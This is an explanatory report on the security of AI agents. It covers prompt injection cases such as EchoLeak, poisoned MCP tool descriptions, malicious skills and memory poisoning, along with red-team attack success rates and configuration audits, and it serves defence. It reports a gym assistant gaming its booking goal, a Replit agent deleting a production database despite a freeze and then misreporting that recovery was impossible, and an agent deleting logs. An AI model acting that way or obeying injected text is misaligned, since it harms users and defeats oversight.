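# Security of AI agents that are misconfigured or manipulated, and of agents built into operating systems

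## How an AI agent works and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a file, sends an email or runs a command. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent acts on its own output. A mistake or a trick can therefore make it delete a record, leak a file or put a false entry in the accounts. Agent security covers the causes of such harm and ways to limit it. Much of it derives from the study of operating systems, whose designers have worked for decades on how to run untrusted programs on machines that hold other people's data.

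The programmer Simon Willison defined an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in its study of four open-source agents. The best known of the four, OpenClaw, runs on the user's machine and works with files, email, calendars and online accounts. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub and had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Other agents are now built into operating systems.

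In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many of the jobs an ordinary office would want an agent to do do not meet these conditions.

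### An invented accounting firm

Suppose an accounting firm has 25 staff and 300 clients, and keeps 40 files on each client, 12,000 in all. Its agent reads a shared mailbox, files the invoices that arrive there, posts them to the ledger and sends email. It does 50 jobs a day and uses a bookkeeper's account, which has access to every client's files.

| Input | What the agent can read | What it can change | What it can send out | Who can write to the input |
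|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | All messages and attachments | Folders and drafts | Email to any address | Anyone who has the address |
| Client files | All 12,000 | Adds, renames and overwrites files | Any file, as an attachment | Staff, and outsiders whose documents the agent files |
| Ledger | All 300 clients' accounts | Posts entries | Any figure, in an email | Staff, and outsiders whose invoices the agent posts |
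| Agent's memory | Notes from earlier jobs | Adds and rewrites notes | Any note, in an email | The agent, from whatever it has read |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | All | Nothing | Their wording, in an email | Whoever set up the agent, and the makers of its tools |

Strangers can write to the mailbox, and what they write can also reach the files, the ledger and the memory, because the agent copies material from the mailbox into all three.

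### One job from start to finish

Suppose a flour supplier emails an invoice for one of the firm's clients, a bakery. The email is the event that starts the agent's run. In other agents, the event can be a chat message or a timer. A gateway, the component that receives events, checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. Some of the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe accept messages only from paired devices or listed accounts. But a mailbox for invoices has to accept mail from strangers, so the firm's gateway lets nearly everything through.

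Next the runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles a text from the agent's standing instructions, the session history, notes from memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. (A skill is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a kind of task and sometimes includes its own programs.) In Pirch and colleagues' scheme, the runtime then adds the event as the user's prompt. Unless the firm arranges things differently, the supplier's email therefore appears where a bookkeeper's request would otherwise be.

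The runtime sends this text to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool. Here the model returns a request to open the attachment. The runtime opens it, adds the contents to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The model's next request is for the bakery's folder, and in later rounds it returns requests to save the invoice there, post a ledger entry and send the supplier a reply. After the fifth tool result, the model returns a message that the job is done, and the run ends. Processing this one invoice took six calls to the model, and the supplier's email was part of the text in all six.

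Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse earlier computation. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the text nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. Pirch and colleagues consider this compaction sensitive because a tool error or a planted sentence can survive it and affect later work. Long-term memory carries the same risk over a longer period. If the firm's agent saves a false bank account number for the flour supplier in March, that number may appear in a ledger entry in June.

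The model has no direct access to the ledger. It produces a request that the runtime carries out, so ordinary software can check the request and block it first. This protects the agent's owner only if such a check is in place. Pirch and colleagues found that in many agents of the OpenClaw type, the model, tools, memory and file access all operate with the same level of trust, and some of the security rules exist only as sentences in the prompt.

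No one fixes the agent's sequence of steps in advance. A skill is a description, not a fixed procedure, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and on whatever else is in the text. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) points out that every pass through the loop is another opportunity for flawed logic, drift from the user's intent or hijacking, and that errors can compound from one pass to the next.

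### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection. For example, a job applicant can use invisible text in a CV to instruct a recruiter's screening system to approve them. The applicant only needs to know that the system will process the CV, and does not need access to the system.

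For years, attackers could exploit a similar weakness in websites by typing database commands into web forms, which the site's database would then run. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they don't separate commands from data. A model processes all its text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from all those before it.

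Developers mark the parts of a prompt to show the model how much weight to give each one. In Codex, every item carries a role for this purpose (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). Training makes models follow such marks most of the time. But the marks go into the same sequence of tokens as everything else, and other text can outweigh the learned tendency to follow them. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere note that persistent attackers have consistently got past this kind of separation, and conjecture that such attackers always will. Nobody has proved this, though the record so far supports it. Blocking known attack phrases does little, according to David C, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

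Training the model to ignore every instruction that comes from outside would make agents much less useful. The supplier's invoice may include a request to quote a reference number, and a letter from the tax office may specify which form to send back. A competent bookkeeper follows both instructions, and the firm wants its agent to do so too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a programming example, in which an agent that learns to use a service from its documentation is following instructions it found in data. The paper adds that even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, since false data can do damage without containing any instructions. For example, a wrong account number on an invoice can send a payment to the wrong account.

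Opinions differ on how much to expect from the model itself. David C suggests that a language model may be a bad choice for a system whose owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Díaz and colleagues also worry that fixed software rules can block useful work because they lack the context to judge a versatile agent's actions, so Google combines them with defences based on the model's reasoning. But neither source treats the model's resistance to manipulation as a guarantee, and a firm choosing an agent should not treat it as one.

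### Five older security terms

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The firm's shared mailbox is one such point, and a web search tool would add another. An agent's outputs are also part of its attack surface. Díaz and colleagues mention agents that put private data in an image address in their answers, which leaked the data as soon as the user's device loaded the image.

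Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer wrote in 1974 that every program should use "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). Filing the bakery's invoice requires at most the bakery's 40 files, but the bookkeeper's account can open 12,000.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what it describes as a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name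 a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

The code that saved the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong later, when somebody widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated reason. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, which it could not keep apart. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user could then pass on only the access they already had.

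The firm's agent is a deputy of this kind. A supplier who cannot open the bakery's payroll file writes an email, and the agent opens the file with the bookkeeper's authority. The agent is also harder to fix than the compiler. Hardy could separate the compiler's two authorities because they entered the program at different places, but a model receives everything as one text, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the firm's agent from filing the invoice, since the flour supplier has no right to write in the bakery's folder. The firm would have to decide which narrow powers to give back to the agent.

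A reference monitor is the component outside the model that allows or refuses each action according to a policy. The firm could, for instance, have its mail software refuse to attach a client's file to any message unless the recipient's address is on that client's record. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* entry traces the idea to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The monitor must see every request and resist tampering, and it is easier to trust if it is small. An instruction telling the agent to take care with attachments meets none of these conditions, because only the model applies it and text that arrives later can override it.

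A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can access. The firm might open each attachment in a sandbox that contains nothing else and has no access to the ledger or the internet. The protection depends on how much of the agent runs inside the sandbox. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the tool Codex supplies for running commands. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, are outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A buyer who hears that an agent "runs in a sandbox" should ask which of its tools run there.

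### Three causes of the same damage

Suppose the bakery's payroll file ends up with the flour supplier. The agent may have been misconfigured by someone who told it to attach the client's recent documents to every reply, thinking only of replies to clients. It may have been manipulated by the supplier, or by someone who had broken into the supplier's email, through a request for the file hidden in the invoice. Or it may have picked the wrong attachment by mistake. In each case the log shows the bookkeeper's account sending a file to a known contact.

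An agent is misconfigured when a setting, default or permission gives it more access, or less checking, than its job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe subtler cases, in which a system may check permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result after circumstances change. An organisation may also review an agent's access on the day of deployment and never again, while other systems come to depend on the agent's output.

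An agent can make mistakes even when it is configured correctly and no one is attacking it. Díaz and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case that came to light in August 2026, in which an AI assistant working for a gym customer in Australia altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. Security agencies call this specification gaming, which means that the agent achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not intend.

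Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for organisations, divides harmful actions into accidental ones, which come from errors in the model, and malicious ones, which come from injected instructions. It leaves out the agent's settings, which often determine how much harm either kind does. In a hypothetical case from the agencies' guidance, an organisation gives an agent that installs software updates broad permission to write to company devices. An insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. It could delete them only because the organisation had given it far more access than patching requires and had not restricted who could give it instructions.

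The causes also differ in how often they lead to failures. If the firm's agent mixes up two clients in one job out of a thousand and handles 50 jobs a day, the firm should expect a mix-up about once every 20 working days. Attacks have no such average rate, because an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version works and then use it again. A wrong setting may have no effect for months and then cause a failure every time the conditions that trigger it arise.

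For the same reason, some safeguards help against only one cause. A filter for hidden instructions will not catch an agent confusing two bakeries, and clearer instructions from the bookkeeper will not stop a determined outsider. The check on outgoing attachments works whatever the cause because it only compares the file with the recipient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for controls outside the model largely because they have this property. The same researchers concede that a policy can be enforced and still be wrong. If someone at the firm has entered the flour supplier's address on the bakery's record, the check will let the payroll file go to the supplier.

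## Judging how easily outside content can steer an agent

An agent's security depends less on controls outside the model if outsiders can rarely steer the agent. Evidence of how often they succeed comes from public cases, in which researchers or criminals successfully attacked a working product, and from tests that count successful attempts.

### Five public cases

Like the accounting firm's agent, Microsoft 365 Copilot has to read mail from strangers. It uses a worker's email, files and chats to answer questions. In 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee and later receive internal material that Copilot had looked up for the employee's own, unrelated question. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, exposed whatever Copilot could look up for that person. The researchers' email got past Microsoft's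 filter for planted instructions. Nothing else kept a stranger's email and confidential files out of the same prompt, or reliably stopped data from leaving with the answer. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its own servers before Aim published in June 2025, and said it knew of no affected customers.

Agents also read text that their users rarely see. When a user connects a tool through MCP, the agent's prompt includes a description written by the tool's maker. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a maker could plant instructions in this description. A tool that appeared to do simple arithmetic led the agent in Cursor, a programming editor, to hand over the user's private login keys and a settings file that can hold credentials for other services. The user had approved the tool after seeing a simplified version of the description the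 model received. Invariant also warned that a maker could change the description after the user approved the tool.

No single company could fix this weakness, because it lay in the way many products connect to tools. Under the MCP specification, applications should distrust tool descriptions from unknown makers, but enforcement is up to the applications. Invariant released a scanner for suspicious descriptions and recommended that applications show users the full descriptions and check that they haven't changed.

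A skill carries more risk than a tool description because it can include its own programs. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offer over a million skills. They also cite a February 2026 report in which VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. Some posed as useful add-ons and led users to install software that steals passwords. On a typical installation, the malicious skills exposed whatever the user's account could open, including saved passwords and keys. OpenClaw's marketplace had not vetted skills before publishing them. Later that month, the project began using VirusTotal to scan every upload and blocking those identified as malicious. The maintainers warned that these scans can miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

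If an agent has long-term memory, a single successful attack can affect later conversations. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page or document could write to the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app and make the app send all of the user's later conversations to a server the attacker controlled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which analyses eleven attacks on real agents, including this one, identifies three missing safeguards. These would have stopped outside content from changing memory that the app trusted as a record of the user's preferences, limited which servers the app could contact and when, and kept information in that memory from reaching an untrusted server. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked the route used to send out the conversations, but outside content could still add memories.

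The most recent case involves other software on the same machine. Claude for Chrome is an extension through which Anthropic's model Claude reads and acts on web pages. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could start any of nine built-in tasks in the user's name. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click starting a task came from the user. The tasks could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and TechRadar adds that one could change sales records in Salesforce.

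Accounts differ on who was at risk. Constantin describes a danger from any extension the user installs, while The Hacker News (2026) reports that the rogue extension must already be able to run code on Claude's website. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task. For users who had switched approval off, the severity score rose from 7.7 to 9.6.

Anthropic had already restricted other extensions to the nine tasks in May, after an earlier flaw let them send Claude any request. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports that Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports within a day and then closed them as resolved. The researchers thought the repair had limited what other extensions could request without limiting which extensions could make requests. On July 7, eight releases later, Manifold confirmed that the flaw could still be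 exploited in the current version.

Neither the Chrome attack nor a skill whose bundled program steals passwords depends on deceiving the model. In the Chrome case, Claude carried out what looked like its user's request. Better training would have helped against EchoLeak, the poisoned tool description and the planted memory, but would have made little difference to these two attacks. A buyer therefore can't use a model's low attack rate to judge the risk from attacks that don't depend on deceiving the model.

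### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of a model's resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. Some of the largest counts come from public red-teaming competitions, in which people look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 30. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) covers only attacks hidden in material the agent reads. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every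 model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two competitions had nearly the same overall attack success rates, 3.3% and 3.2%, but this doesn't show that agents' resistance to attack stayed the same over the year. The earlier competition included attacks that participants typed directly to the agent, and the models and tasks were different. The averages also combine skilled attackers with beginners, so they understate what the best participants could do.

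Gray Swan, the security firm behind both competitions, has turned the strongest entries into a fixed test of 1,804 attacks that had each worked on several models. The test covers 37 scenarios in which the planted text is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Anthropic published results from it on September 1, 2026, in the system card (the safety report that a laboratory issues with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. With fifteen tries, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

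Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the recent competitions, because those attacks were tailored to the models and would have made the comparison unfair to them. Gray Swan tested rival models through their public interfaces, which may have had extra safeguards.

A score on this test also goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that when Opus 5 came out, attackers succeeded against it in 2.0% of cases after fifteen tries. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and had begun to count answers from the older models that sometimes respond in place of Opus 5. Anyone comparing figures from two system cards has to check that the test stayed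 the same.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, and a higher one for indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content. The higher rate is more relevant to the accounting firm, because its attackers write to the mailbox and have no access to the chat.

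PromptArmor, an AI security company, advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark in which any attack on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. Its tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the usual attacks very well but still fails on some work that resembles what a company would give it.

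### What repeated tries do to a small number

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
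|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt to manipulate a model is a tenth as likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. This added resistance is more useful when each attempt takes effort than when the attacker can just send another email.

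Repeated attack attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder reported that a strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula for independent attempts would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some tasks are vulnerable to almost any decent attack, while repeated attempts don't help on tasks that withstand every attack.

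As an extreme case, suppose 100 offices use the same agent. At one office, the agent's tools and instructions are set up in a way that lets every attack work, and at the other 99 no attack works. The average success rate is 1% per try. After 100 tries at each office, the attacker has got into only one, whereas they would be expected to get into about 63 if every try had an independent 1% chance of working. An office can't tell from the 1% average whether it is the vulnerable one.

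However, the chance of success per try can rise as an attacker learns. The formula assumes that the hundredth email is no better than the first, but an attacker who sees which attempts come close can improve them. Success at one organisation also makes success at others more likely. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that summarises it and follows its hidden instruction. If those agents share a model and similar settings, the attack may well succeed against most of them or fail against most of them, so many customers of a popular agent could be harmed on the same day. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker, because someone may notice the failures and stop the attack.

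### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks tests how well a model resists known tricks. Gray Swan built Shade, an automated attacker that combines search, machine learning and advice from human experts, to test what happens when the attacker improves. In the coding tests in Anthropic's September card, Shade trained on 40 scenarios, then attacked the listed models in the same scenarios, with 200 tries at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

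The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios out of 40 in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning. The probes in the last column are programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
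|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it had the worst result of the four against the stronger one. The earlier figures would have misled a buyer about which of the two was more resistant in coding work.

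Probes cut the attacker's success rate per try against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. An attacker with 200 tries can still succeed at least once even when each try is less likely to work. Probes therefore help most where something else limits the number of tries, such as a rule that suspends a sender after a few suspicious messages.

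The result for Fable 5.1 also includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as connected with hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can withstand a trained attacker, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks. The classifiers controlled which requests reached it and may have diverted the hardest ones to another model. The combined result matters more to customers, who get whichever model answers. In this case, classifiers meant to stop people from using the model for hacking had increased the risk that outside content would steer the agent.

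Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. In a test where the agent operates a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 tries, or 0.07%. Anthropic also tested agents in a web browser, with ten tries in each of 110 prepared environments. Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 1,100 tries with safeguards off, and in none with the company's strongest safeguards on. Those safeguards combine the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

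The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded. If it were 0.27%, 1,100 independent tries would all fail about one time in twenty. But ten tries in the same environment are hardly independent. If we count each of the 110 environments as one try, the same reasoning allows a rate of up to about 2.7%. The testers also reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not at their strongest.

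OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly explains in its change log that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Can training make a model resistant enough?

Reported success rates for these attacks have fallen steeply. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 tries, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. By September, the corresponding rate per try for Fable 5.1 was 0.07%. Tests and attackers differ between system cards, so the comparison is not an exact measure of progress, but changes in the tests alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better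 than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included, although Anthropic also found the new model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real-world conditions. Shade practises on the same scenarios in which it is later tested, and gets hundreds of tries. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and risks being discovered with each failed attempt. In products that have both the probes and the classifier for outgoing actions, an attacker also has to defeat both.

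These points are reasonable, but they are weaker for some organisations than for others. Someone who wants to attack users of a widely sold agent can buy the same agent and practise on it in private, where failures alert nobody. An unusual arrangement of tools would protect the accounting firm better than an off-the-shelf one, though the firm could not know by how much. The two layers also multiply each other's effect only to the extent that they fail independently. If each let through 10% of attacks at random, 1% would pass both. But an attack that looks like an ordinary business request might get past both for the same reason, and then the second layer would add little protection.

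On the other side, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues largely from history. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately altered pictures, and attackers repeatedly got past the defences. The paper identifies the same pattern in language models, where attackers keep succeeding without substantially more effort. It therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, whose good behaviour may reduce how much other defences have to stop but must never be the data's only protection.

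*The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) directly supports this view. It examined twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference arises because attackers can study a defence only after a defender publishes or installs it, so a test that uses only earlier attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is. Anthropic cites this study in its card as a reason to distrust fixed tests.

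The National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 post compares prompt injection with database attacks, which gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Training a model makes it less likely to obey a planted command but, unlike a parameterised query, does not keep that command separate from the real ones. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted in August, that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

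Schneier wrote before the sharpest improvements, and for some kinds of work his tone now sounds dated, since a failure rate of 0.07% against a trained attacker is a different situation from 17.8%. Neither figure contradicts his claim, however, because he was writing about whether an agent is secure, and at either rate some attacks still succeed. Much of the dispute arises because the laboratories measure how often attacks work, while their critics want a guarantee that certain actions cannot happen, which no success rate can provide.

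The critics and the laboratories disagree on one factual question, whether resistance carries over to attacks the developers haven't seen. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 suggests that it carried over poorly in coding. The 2,826 failed attacks on Fable 5.1 suggest that it may have begun to carry over better. A stronger test would train an attacker against Fable 5.1 itself, without the older model stepping in, but Anthropic's September card contains no such result. Until one exists, the critics have the stronger argument about guarantees, though the laboratories have shown that a good model makes successful attacks rarer.

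Newer models are sometimes less robust than their predecessors. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports another decline in robustness, in Claude Mythos 5. Simula's researchers objected that the system card disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A vendor's model update can therefore make an agent easier to steer even if the customer changes nothing.

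### Finding the figure that fits

The accounting firm's agent uses tools for mail, files and the ledger. Tool use has the best result in Anthropic's September card, with an attack success rate of 0.0% against Fable 5.1 after fifteen tries. But that figure comes from the fixed list of attacks. The adaptive attacker was used only on coding and on operating a computer through its screen, so the card doesn't show how well a mail-reading agent would resist someone who keeps improving the email. The alarming coding figure is not a good substitute, because the firm's agent writes no code.

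The model in the product may also differ from the one tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on November 9, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. A firm that asks a vendor about resistance needs to know which model will answer, including any older model that sometimes takes over. It also needs to know whether the safeguards used in the test are switched on in the product, and whether the attackers in the test were allowed to adapt.

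Suppose the answers are good, and the firm settles on 0.1% as a fair guess for the chance that a well-made malicious email succeeds. If attackers send 100 of these in a year and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. A model ten times as resistant would lower that to 1.0%, as long as attackers did not improve. With either model, a successful email could expose 12,000 client files through the bookkeeper's account. If the agent could open only the 40 files of the client it was working for, a successful email could expose only those 40, however skilled the attacker was.

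## Finding dangerous settings before an attacker does

A setting determines how many files the accounting firm's agent can open, and the firm can check its settings before anyone attacks. Many buyers keep the settings the maker chose. To test how safe that is, Pirch and colleagues installed four agents, mostly with the recommended settings, and tried 16 attacks on them. The agents were OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw; Nanobot, a deliberately small program; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The researchers delivered each attack through a chat message or a skill they had written, and counted it as a success if it worked at least once in three tries. The table leaves out attacks on features that an agent lacked.

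| What the attacks tried to get past | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside contact | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
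| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks that a sandbox should stop worked on it. The other three agents had sandboxes and stopped 13 of 15 attempts at the same attacks. Sandboxes did little against some other attacks. In all four agents, one user could extract another user's conversations and make the agent message people it had no reason to contact, so a buyer who picks a product for its security still has to review the settings.

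### Five kinds of risk

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which divides the risks of agents into five kinds. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its credentials. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation puts the system together, for example with a component nobody has vetted. Behaviour risks cover anything unexpected the agent does, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one failure can spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out afterwards which part of the system caused an action.

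An owner can do little about the model's behaviour, so a review of settings deals mainly with privileges, configuration and structure, starting with access.

### Access broader than the job

Agents often get too much access because someone connects them through an existing account. The bookkeeper's account already worked, so nobody at the firm had to set up another. The firm can find the excess by comparing what the account can open with what the agent's jobs require. At 40 files per client, 50 jobs a day involve at most 2,000 files, a sixth of what the account can open.

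The reviewer should also ask who can give the agent tasks. OpenClaw's maintainers warn in their documentation that anyone who can message a shared agent can steer all its tools. They accept a shared agent for a single team that uses it only for business. It should run on a dedicated machine or in a container, under its own operating-system account, and nobody should sign it in to personal Apple or Google accounts. The six agencies recommend limiting an agent's permissions to the exact resources, operations and times its task needs.

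An agent with excess access can cause damage even without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin reported on social media that he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

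Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. This corrects the agent's access, because an agent building an application needs a database to test on but rarely needs to be able to delete the live one.

### Permission checked only at start-up

A permission that was right when the agent started can become wrong while it runs. The agencies illustrate this with an imaginary company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check for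 every request. Because this agent is poorly isolated from the ones that handle billing and refunds, the attacker moves on to those, reads customers' data and manipulates payments.

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical. In some cases, OpenClaw checked one resource or action and the agent then used a different one. In others, permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. One lesson was that tasks already under way should lose access as soon as the owner revokes it. The project has fixed all the flaws that needed action.

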